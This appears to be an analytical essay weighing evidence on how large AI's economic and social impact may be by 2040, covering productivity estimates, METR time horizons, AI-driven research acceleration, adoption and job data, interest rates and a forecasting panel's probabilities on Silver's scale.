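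A simple calculation shows that the two results could be consistent. Suppose writing code takes a share *w* of a developer's time, AI makes it eight times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output is then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *w* + *w*/8). For this to equal 1.3, *w* must be about 26%, which is within the range of 9% to 61% that earlier studies found. If AI then made coding instantaneous, output would be 36% above its original level instead of 30%. But more lines of code don't always mean faster work, and some releases are much more valuable than others, so the calculation shows only that Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is plausible.

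One objection is that AI may also learn to decide and deliver. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do?*, points out that experts have often been wrong about which tasks machines can't do. Economists used to say that machines could do only routine tasks, but machines have since done non-routine tasks too. He thinks it is better to assume that machines will gradually and unpredictably take over more tasks.

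Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more decisions to AI. They expect human decision-making to move to harder questions, since a decision that every company can delegate gives none of them an advantage. That could go on for a long time, but only while people answer some harder questions better than AI. They also argue that society can use laws and norms to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers disappear. This is partly a recommendation, and a ceiling that depends on it might not hold if governments changed the laws.

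The evidence from developers also supports a floor. If developers make 30% more releases in the same time, each release takes 23% less labour. Saving 23% on all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of output, would raise total factor productivity by about 7.6%. Once firms had invested in response, output per hour would be about 11% higher. So if AI helped every office as much as it appears to have helped these developers, its impact would be about as large as the internet's, without replacing most office workers. However, this estimate leaves out the cost of the AI, and most other professions have probably benefited less so far.

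### A floor from frozen progress

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a floor by imagining that progress in AI would soon stop. In his scenario, AI gets about as good as models one generation after GPT-4, which aren't dramatically more useful than GPT-4 itself. He expected that developers would still make these models at least ten times cheaper and build better software around them, and that people would learn to prompt them and fit them into their work. He concluded that, given time, such models would inevitably take AI to at least level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale, the same level as the internet.

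Cheaper models and better software were reasonable to expect, but it was less clear that they would be enough. In the early experiments that Daron Acemoglu used, the average labour saving was 27%. At that rate, an internet-sized gain within ten years would require AI to help with about three-quarters of all cognitive work, roughly ten times as much as Acemoglu expected it to affect, even if firms finished investing in time. The floor is much easier to defend over several decades, but Mowshowitz gave no date.

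Using AI doesn't always produce value either. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier technologies had already captured those gains. They also say competition in law and scientific research turns higher productivity into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but nobody else benefits.

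Nobody can observe the world Mowshowitz imagined, in which AI progress stops, because progress has continued. GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it strange to change one's mind about AI because of a single product. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors criticised Google for not releasing the prompt, code or logs behind its claim, but accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that AI agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

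The same argument now applies to much better models, which strengthens the case for the floor. Sceptics about AI mostly accept the floor too, if no deadline is attached. Evans puts AI level with the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity. But an internet-sized impact within ten years is still uncertain, because it depends on how quickly firms reorganise.

### From level 9 to level 10

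Mowshowitz also argues that AI could hardly stop at level 9, the level of agriculture and the printing press. He expects any substantial advance beyond the models in his frozen scenario to take AI to at least level 9, and an AI that powerful could probably help to build *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people. He would rate superintelligence at least a 10, even if people stayed in control. That rating is partly a matter of definition, since Silver's main example of a 10 is AI taking control from humans.

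An AI that automated most office work would be a good test of this argument. If AI did all cognitive work for free and everyone it replaced moved to other jobs, output would rise by about 80%, or eight times an internet-sized gain. That seems large enough for level 9, and it could happen without superintelligence. People would still do the physical half of the work and could stay in charge.

Mowshowitz's best reply is that AI research is mostly office work, so an AI that could do office work could probably do AI research too. *AI 2027* predicts that fully automating coding would lead within a year to AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, according to *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay that disputes such forecasts.

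The answer depends on whether AI can do all research tasks or only most of them. Suppose AI did 80% of research tasks for free and the researchers moved to the remaining 20%. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use, this would be equivalent to having ten times as much research effort. Progress would be much faster for a while, but people would still limit its speed. They would probably still choose which ideas to pursue and judge the results, just as people still do the deciding and delivering in software. An AI that mastered those tasks in every office could probably run AI research too. It would then be hard to see why AI would stop at level 9.

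The coding agents that Narayanan and Kapoor describe were still far from that. In records that developers chose to share, only 44% of the code agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes. Changes made with little supervision of the AI introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human work. Agents like these could spread through most offices as assistants, but they would have to become much more reliable to automate most of the work. Many small improvements might make them reliable enough, so AI could reach level 9 without a sudden leap that would also take it to 10.

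Mowshowitz himself takes one argument against very powerful AI seriously. Progress might follow an *S-curve*, rising quickly and then levelling off as developers run out of training data and new techniques. He admits it is "not so implausible" that AI is already near the top of the curve. But if progress can level off before AI automates most office work, it can also level off afterwards. One reader of his post adds that very powerful AI might come, but not this century. A forecaster setting a floor for 2040 therefore can't simply raise it from 9 to 10 and has to estimate how likely AI is to reach 10 by then if it reaches 9.

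### What the lack of a known limit proves

Evans says some people in the technology industry think AI is more like the Industrial Revolution than the internet. A common argument for this view is that earlier platforms had known limits, while nobody knows the limits of AI. Evans can't easily dismiss this argument because he has already accepted its premise.

It does show that he shouldn't put the ceiling at the internet. A forecaster who gave AI a 5% chance of having more impact than the internet, because she thought models were close to their limit, should raise that figure when she learns that nobody knows where the limit is. But she has no reason to raise her floor, because models with no known limit might still stop improving next year.

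The argument also gives no reason to choose the Industrial Revolution over other comparisons, because the lack of a known limit is equally compatible with explosive growth and with an impact only slightly larger than the internet's. Even if AI's abilities had no limit, its impact would still depend on energy, laws and the tasks that people keep for themselves.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* gives a better argument for the larger comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed brain power. If machines replace brain power too, it isn't clear what will be left for people to do. So AI might have a much larger effect than the internet, which left most of the thinking to people. But the argument only works if AI replaces nearly all brain power, because otherwise people can move to whatever mental work remains.

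Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are mostly subjective and philosophical, and concern the history and future of technological change rather than the technology itself. This describes Evans and his critics fairly well, since they could agree about everything AI can do today and still disagree about whether it is more like smartphones or steam engines. But some of their disagreement is about facts that can be tested later. By 2035, for example, it should be clear whether most offices still need people to decide what to do and check the results.

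## Reading the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Researchers and statisticians already track what AI can do, who uses it, and what happens to output and jobs. This gives some evidence about AI's eventual impact, but an internet-sized impact and a much larger one could look alike this early. An indicator can help estimate the size of the impact only if we would expect a larger impact to produce a different reading by now than a smaller one.

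People also tend to pick the indicators that suit them. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who, like him, consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at markets. A critic responded by citing measures of AI's abilities, which have grown exponentially.

### The length of task AI can complete

An internet-sized impact requires AI that helps reliably with office work, and it could happen even if AI's abilities levelled off soon. An impact the size of the Industrial Revolution would require AI to take over nearly all research tasks, so if one is coming, AI's abilities should still be improving. If a larger impact is coming within a decade or two, AI should already be able to manage long projects or be improving fast enough to manage them soon.

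METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures these abilities by a model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

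chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

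However, the 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, but the best models were passing most of the tasks it had. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

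*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and others more open-ended. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will go on deciding what to do for some time.

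Most of METR's older tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times come mainly from contractors who were new to the project. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's daily work.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with what AI companies say about their own work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's earlier results gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also says the gap is widening.

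OpenAI's figures look better at 50% success. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the formula above, we get the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
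|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months on METR's original chart, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This is a rough calculation from two figures for each month, and it extrapolates to much shorter tasks than those figures cover. But it suggests that Naam and the people he criticises could both be right. OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to finish a long task, and they still fail too many short ones for people to stop checking their work.

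Rising horizons are good evidence against a ceiling on AI's impact well below that of the internet. They are much weaker evidence that the impact will be larger than the internet's, because a model can keep getting better at programming while people still have to do the bottleneck tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable leads 167 to 164 in software engineering.

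By late November both companies had released newer versions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. A single index can't show this kind of uneven ability.

An index point has no fixed meaning outside the tests. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the four points between Sol and Astra would mean tasks about 1.7 times as long, but the rule comes from METR's tasks and shares their weaknesses. A steadily rising index is compatible with an impact of any size. A faster rise caused by AI doing the research would be evidence for the larger outcomes.

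### Use by people and firms

AI can hardly have an internet-sized impact by the mid-2030s if few firms use it, so it would have been a bad sign for that forecast if only 2% or 3% of firms used AI by now. An impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's would also need wide use eventually, though that could take much longer. A forecast of explosive growth doesn't imply that any particular share of firms uses AI, because the growth could begin in a few laboratories and factories while most firms carried on as before.

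The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. If adoption follows an S-curve, it makes more sense to extrapolate the ratio of users to non-users, which rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in those eight months. If that ratio kept growing by the same percentage every eight months, half of all firms would use AI by about the end of 2029.

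Both dates leave time for an internet-sized impact by the mid-2030s. But the survey counts firms rather than output, so a shop that writes its newsletter with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has reorganised around AI.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed individuals instead. In August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. The internet reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its first model.

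AI spread about twice as fast as the internet, partly because its users didn't have to wait for computers to get cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. Fast early adoption makes a flop less likely, but it is little reason to expect an impact larger than the internet's.

### Company earnings and national output

An internet-sized impact would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade. An Industrial-Revolution-sized impact would, on the weakest reading, add 1.3 points a year, and the increase would persist. Either could be under way without showing up in the 2026 data, because firms take years to reorganise. Explosive growth would be obvious without a statistical test if it had already begun.

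In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year before. The figure is self-reported, and few companies can know what they would have earned without AI. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would still be 37% if all of those companies had doubled their gains from AI. Still, the flat share suggests that more companies are adopting AI than are finding ways to profit from it.

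Narayanan and Kapoor described a gap between writing code and releasing it. Consistent with this, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Each release therefore involved up to about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

Bick and colleagues also asked workers how much time AI saved them. They estimated from the late 2024 answers that AI could have raised American productivity by about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of an internet-sized gain. Workers may misjudge how much time they save or spend it on something that adds no output. AI has also improved a great deal since late 2024.

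National statistics avoid these problems but have too much noise. American labour productivity grew by about 2% a year between 2017 and 2024, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, and most of those years came before ChatGPT. Suppose yearly growth typically strays 1.2 points from its trend because of recessions, recoveries and measurement errors. The number of years it takes to be fairly sure that the trend has changed is then about:

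years needed = (2 × 1.2 ÷ change in the trend)²

By this calculation, a change of one point takes about six years to detect. If AI had started to add a full point in 2025, economists would have good evidence of it around 2030. Distinguishing an extra 1.0 points from an extra 1.3 would take 64 years, so economists can't use growth rates to tell the internet from the weakest version of the Industrial Revolution in time to be useful. A forecaster would learn more by watching whether the extra growth stops after a decade, as the internet's did in 2004.

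### Jobs

If AI's impact resembles that of the internet or the Industrial Revolution, the mix of jobs will probably change without a lasting fall in employment. Employment would eventually fall under the larger change Steve Newman describes, in which AI learns new jobs faster than people do.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. It compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company could not explain the result. The August 2026 update found a wider gap of 19%, but no widespread displacement.

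Critics point out that technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A comparison within firms doesn't fully answer this objection, because a company short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior sales staff. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at all occupations in 2025 and found that the mix of jobs was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records up to 2024 and found practically no effect on earnings or hours.

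These findings are compatible. If young people in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% gap would amount to less than 0.4% of all jobs, and some of those people would have found other work. The Stanford result could be an early sign of a large change, or the usual difficulty beginners face when a new tool arrives. The employment data so far are evidence only against the claim that AI is already replacing workers faster than they can move to other jobs.

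### AI research done by AI

The outcomes differ most in whether AI speeds up its own development. An internet-sized impact doesn't require any speed-up. For an Industrial-Revolution-sized impact through research, AI would have to speed up science in general and keep doing so, and AI research is a likely place to start. A larger outcome within a decade or two would probably require each generation of AI to make the next one arrive sooner.

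Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said that its agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

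METR made the most independent assessment so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. It attributed most of the present acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

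Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the published version "is missing too much", and adds that METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

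METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July.

Some of the acceleration may have other explanations. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If that is right, the field has sped up much less than Anthropic has. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on judgement may be slower.

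Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers would be consistent with a doubling of progress if the 12-fold gain applied to about 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, which is the pattern weak links would produce.

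Even a real doubling doesn't prove that acceleration will continue. In September 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain it. Suppose AI has raised the speed of progress from 1 to 2. Each increase leads to better models, which raise the speed again, but by only half as much. The speed goes to 2.5, then 2.75, and never passes 3. If each increase caused another just as large, the speed would keep rising without limit.

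METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment. Its researchers understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The doubling could be a one-off gain from better tools or the start of a much larger increase. If the same measure were still about 2 in late 2027, a one-off gain would look more likely, while a value of 4 would be strong evidence of feedback.

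The speed of AI research is still the best available indicator of whether AI's impact will be about as large as the internet's or larger. Its main weakness is that it leaves out slower fields such as medicine and energy.

### Investment, revenue and interest rates

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips for AI. This shows that their managers expect to earn a lot, but managers can be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far too much cable in the late 1990s and many of them went bankrupt, although the internet turned out to be as important as they had hoped. We would expect heavy investment before an internet-sized impact, and it would probably look much the same before a larger one.

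Revenue is better evidence because customers are paying for something they already have. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, a 10% gain is worth $3 trillion a year. If the companies that sell AI kept a tenth of that, they would earn $300 billion a year in the United States alone. The leading AI companies report annual revenue in the tens of billions, which is well short of $300 billion but large enough to make it believable. Revenue can't set a ceiling on AI's impact, because competition could push prices so low that customers would keep nearly all of the gain.

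At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of its AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. But researchers don't pay these prices themselves, and few other workers are likely to value AI as highly.

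Interest rates reflect the expectations of a far larger group of people. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that both explosive growth and human extinction would raise *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, as soon as investors expected them. People who think they will soon be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who think they will soon be dead. Lenders then have to offer savers more. A standard formula for the growth part is:

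real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth of consumption per person

Here *γ* measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. An internet-sized boost to growth raises the rate to 4%, and explosive growth of 30% raises it to 31%.

In late 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year. Investors clearly were not sure that explosive growth would begin in five years, because the formula would then have put the ten-year rate at about 17%, the average of five years at 3% and five at 31%. A 10% chance of that outcome is much harder to rule out, because it raises the rate by only 1.4 points in a simple weighted average. An internet-sized boom that investors were sure of would add about as much, and government borrowing or a change in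 central bank policy could hide either effect. The formula also gives too high a rate for ordinary growth, so changes in the rate are more informative than its level.

Chow and his co-authors accept that investors may be wrong about AI. Interest rates could also stay low before explosive growth if a few owners received nearly all the new income, since most savers would then have no reason to save less. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth soon, but weaker evidence that it won't happen.

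### How well each indicator separates the outcomes

"Larger" in the table covers both Industrial-Revolution-sized and explosive outcomes.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Self-reported? | Internet-sized or smaller? | Internet-sized or larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Still rising, with weaker results on judgement | No | Fairly well | Poorly |
| OpenAI's agents on real research tasks | 46% success on tasks of two to four hours | Yes, by the company | Fairly well | Somewhat |
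| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 for GPT-6 Astra | No | Somewhat | Poorly, unless it speeds up |
| American firms using AI | About 22% (July 2026) | Yes, by firms to the Census Bureau | Somewhat | Hardly at all |
| Companies reporting any effect on earnings | 37%, unchanged in a year | Yes, by companies to McKinsey | Somewhat | Hardly at all |
| Coding activity and releases | Up by as much as 180% and by 30% | No | Somewhat | Poorly |
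| National productivity growth | No clear break yet | No | Well, but only after about six years | Only if growth is explosive or the boom doesn't end |
| Jobs of young workers in exposed occupations | 19% gap | No | Poorly | Poorly so far |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Company data that METR analysed | Somewhat | Best available, but uncertain |
| Investment | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Yes, in company accounts | Poorly | Poorly |
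| Revenue of AI companies | Tens of billions of dollars a year each for the leaders | Yes, by the companies | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Real interest rates | A little under 2% (late 2025) | No | Hardly at all | Only for explosive growth or extinction that investors expect soon |

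## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Most of the indicators from 2025 and 2026 are compatible with several levels of impact, but a forecaster can still estimate how likely each level is by a given date. Hundreds of people have done this for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

### The panel and its question

The institute launched a regular survey in June 2025, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The survey's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy. Each of these groups counts for a quarter of the experts' results. The institute also surveys 60 *superforecasters*, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group were keen participants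 in the institute's earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but these participants may still think about forecasts more carefully than most Americans do.

In the first survey, participants gave the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would be at each of six levels of Nate Silver's scale by the end of 2040. The institute shortened his descriptions of the levels.

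| Level | Description | Examples given to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | An epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

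Silver puts the internet at level 8, but the institute left it out of the examples. A participant who expected AI to have the same impact as the internet might therefore have chosen level 8, or level 7 because social media is listed there. Level 10 doesn't require AI to take control from humans, so it covers a wonderful future as well as a terrible one.

The 2040 date also makes the comparison ambiguous. ChatGPT will be 18 years old by the end of that year, while electricity has had well over a century to change society. Some participants may have compared AI's impact by 2040 with everything electricity has done so far, and others with what electricity had done at a similar age.

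The institute will never score these forecasts because it considers the question inherently subjective. It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations but no reward for accuracy.

### What the panel expects

The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, experts on average now give 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for the lower levels. The table compares these figures with those from the first survey, which come from Murphy and colleagues and the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

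| | Experts, summer 2025 | Experts, spring 2026 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Public, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 or higher | 63% | 70% | 65.5% | 43% |
| Level 9 or higher | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |

Some of the change could come from different people answering, but the mean level also rose among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's mean hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who consider level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often favoured level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

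Individual forecasts changed more than the mean did, because most of the large changes cancelled out. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. If each level is ten times the last, about a quarter of the panel changed their estimate of AI's impact by more than a factor of ten in nine months, so many participants probably don't hold their forecasts very firmly.

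An average can also hide disagreement. The average for level 10 would be 11% if every expert gave it 11%, or if one expert in nine were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. On the panel's questions about quantities, such as working hours, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between forecasters and half from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

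Many experts in the 2026 survey seem to think AI could reach level 9 while people are still better at some office jobs. They also considered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at an affordable price. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20%, well below the 35% for level 9 or higher by 2040, though medians and averages don't combine exactly. The experts also consider level 9 about twice as likely as level 10, whereas Zvi Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9.

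### Why participants disagree

Murphy and colleagues summarised the explanations participants gave in 2025. Many who chose high levels argued that AI will add to human intelligence and eventually surpass it, which no earlier technology could do. They expected AI to then improve itself, and they also pointed to its fast adoption. One participant thought that replacing most human labour might force societies to adopt a new economic model, as industrialisation helped bring in capitalism, and that this would put AI at level 9.

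Participants who chose low levels mostly wrote about bottlenecks, especially energy, chips and production capacity. One compared the economy to world shipping, where a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now if trade grew enormously. This participant suggested there may be thousands of such bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. Another asked what AI would give the average citizen beyond better games and cheaper goods, since people want things like better healthcare.

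One sceptic said that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, computers took about 25, and the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Counting from ChatGPT, AI will by 2040 have had more time than the integrated circuit took, but less than computers or the internet took. So even this sceptic's examples suggest that level 8 by 2040 is possible, though far from certain.

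Participants disagreed about AI's level even in 2025. Some thought it was at level 5 or 6, many of the optimists thought it had reached 7, and a few argued for 8 in rich countries because AI was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. If the tenfold rule holds, levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand. These people were looking at the same technology, so some of the disagreement about 2040 must come from how they read the scale.

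The experts may underestimate technical progress. In the 2026 survey, their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. A forecaster might therefore raise the panel's probabilities for the higher levels, but only a little, because AI can improve much faster than firms learn to use it.

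### A disputed question in the same survey

The first survey also contained a question about general AI progress by 2030, with a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But participants had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

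A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explained the mistake with an election. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share he should predict for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, not 20%.

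The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But the new wording can't show what participants had in mind, and some of them probably gave their own probability of that scenario by mistake.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected almost no progress had no matching scenario, and the choice of scenarios may have raised other people's expectations. One of the paper's authors replied that participants could pick the slow scenario for anything slower, since they only had to choose the best match.

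The mistake about vote shares doesn't affect the forecasts on Silver's scale, because participants gave probabilities for AI's level directly. The objection to the scenarios still applies, but less strongly. The scale goes down to inventions as minor as a brand of windscreen wipers, so participants who expected little from AI had low levels to choose from. But people who see six options may give each some probability just because it is listed. If the institute had merged levels 5 to 7 and split level 10 into a good and a bad version, the experts might have given the two versions more than 11% between them. The institute would have to try both wordings on similar groups to find out.

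### Why the mean level misleads

Participants read that Silver's scale is "roughly logarithmic". If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 2026 forecast gives the expected impact in this table, where a level-8 impact equals 1.

| Level | Probability | Size | Probability × size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 0.1 at most | 0.03 | 0.2% |
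| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.40 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11.00 | 80% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.78 | |

Level 10 accounts for about 80% of the expected impact, although the experts think it has only an 11% chance. The expected impact is nearly 14 times a level-8 impact and corresponds to a level of about 9.1. The mean level, 8.06, corresponds to only 1.15 times a level-8 impact, about a twelfth of the expected impact.

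The mean level also barely changes with the probability of level 10, which matters most to the expected impact. If the experts cut that probability from 11% to 5% and moved those 6 points to level 8, the mean level would fall by only 0.12, but the expected impact would fall by 43%. The superforecasters' expected impact is about 11.2, and nearly all of the gap between them and the experts comes from a difference of 2.5 percentage points in the probability they assign to level 10.

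These results depend on the doubtful tenfold rule. If each level had only three times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for about 46% of the expected impact. Reporting the chance of reaching each level is safer: 70% for at least level 8, 35% for at least level 9 and 11% for level 10.

For a pension forecast, a government might plan around level 8 or lower, which has a 65% chance. For disaster planning, it should care more about the 11%, and about how much of that 11% consists of bad outcomes.

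### Updating on new evidence

*Bayes' rule* describes how a forecaster should change her probabilities when she learns something new. For each level, she asks how likely the observation would be if AI were heading for that level:

new probability = old probability × chance of the observation at that level ÷ overall chance of the observation

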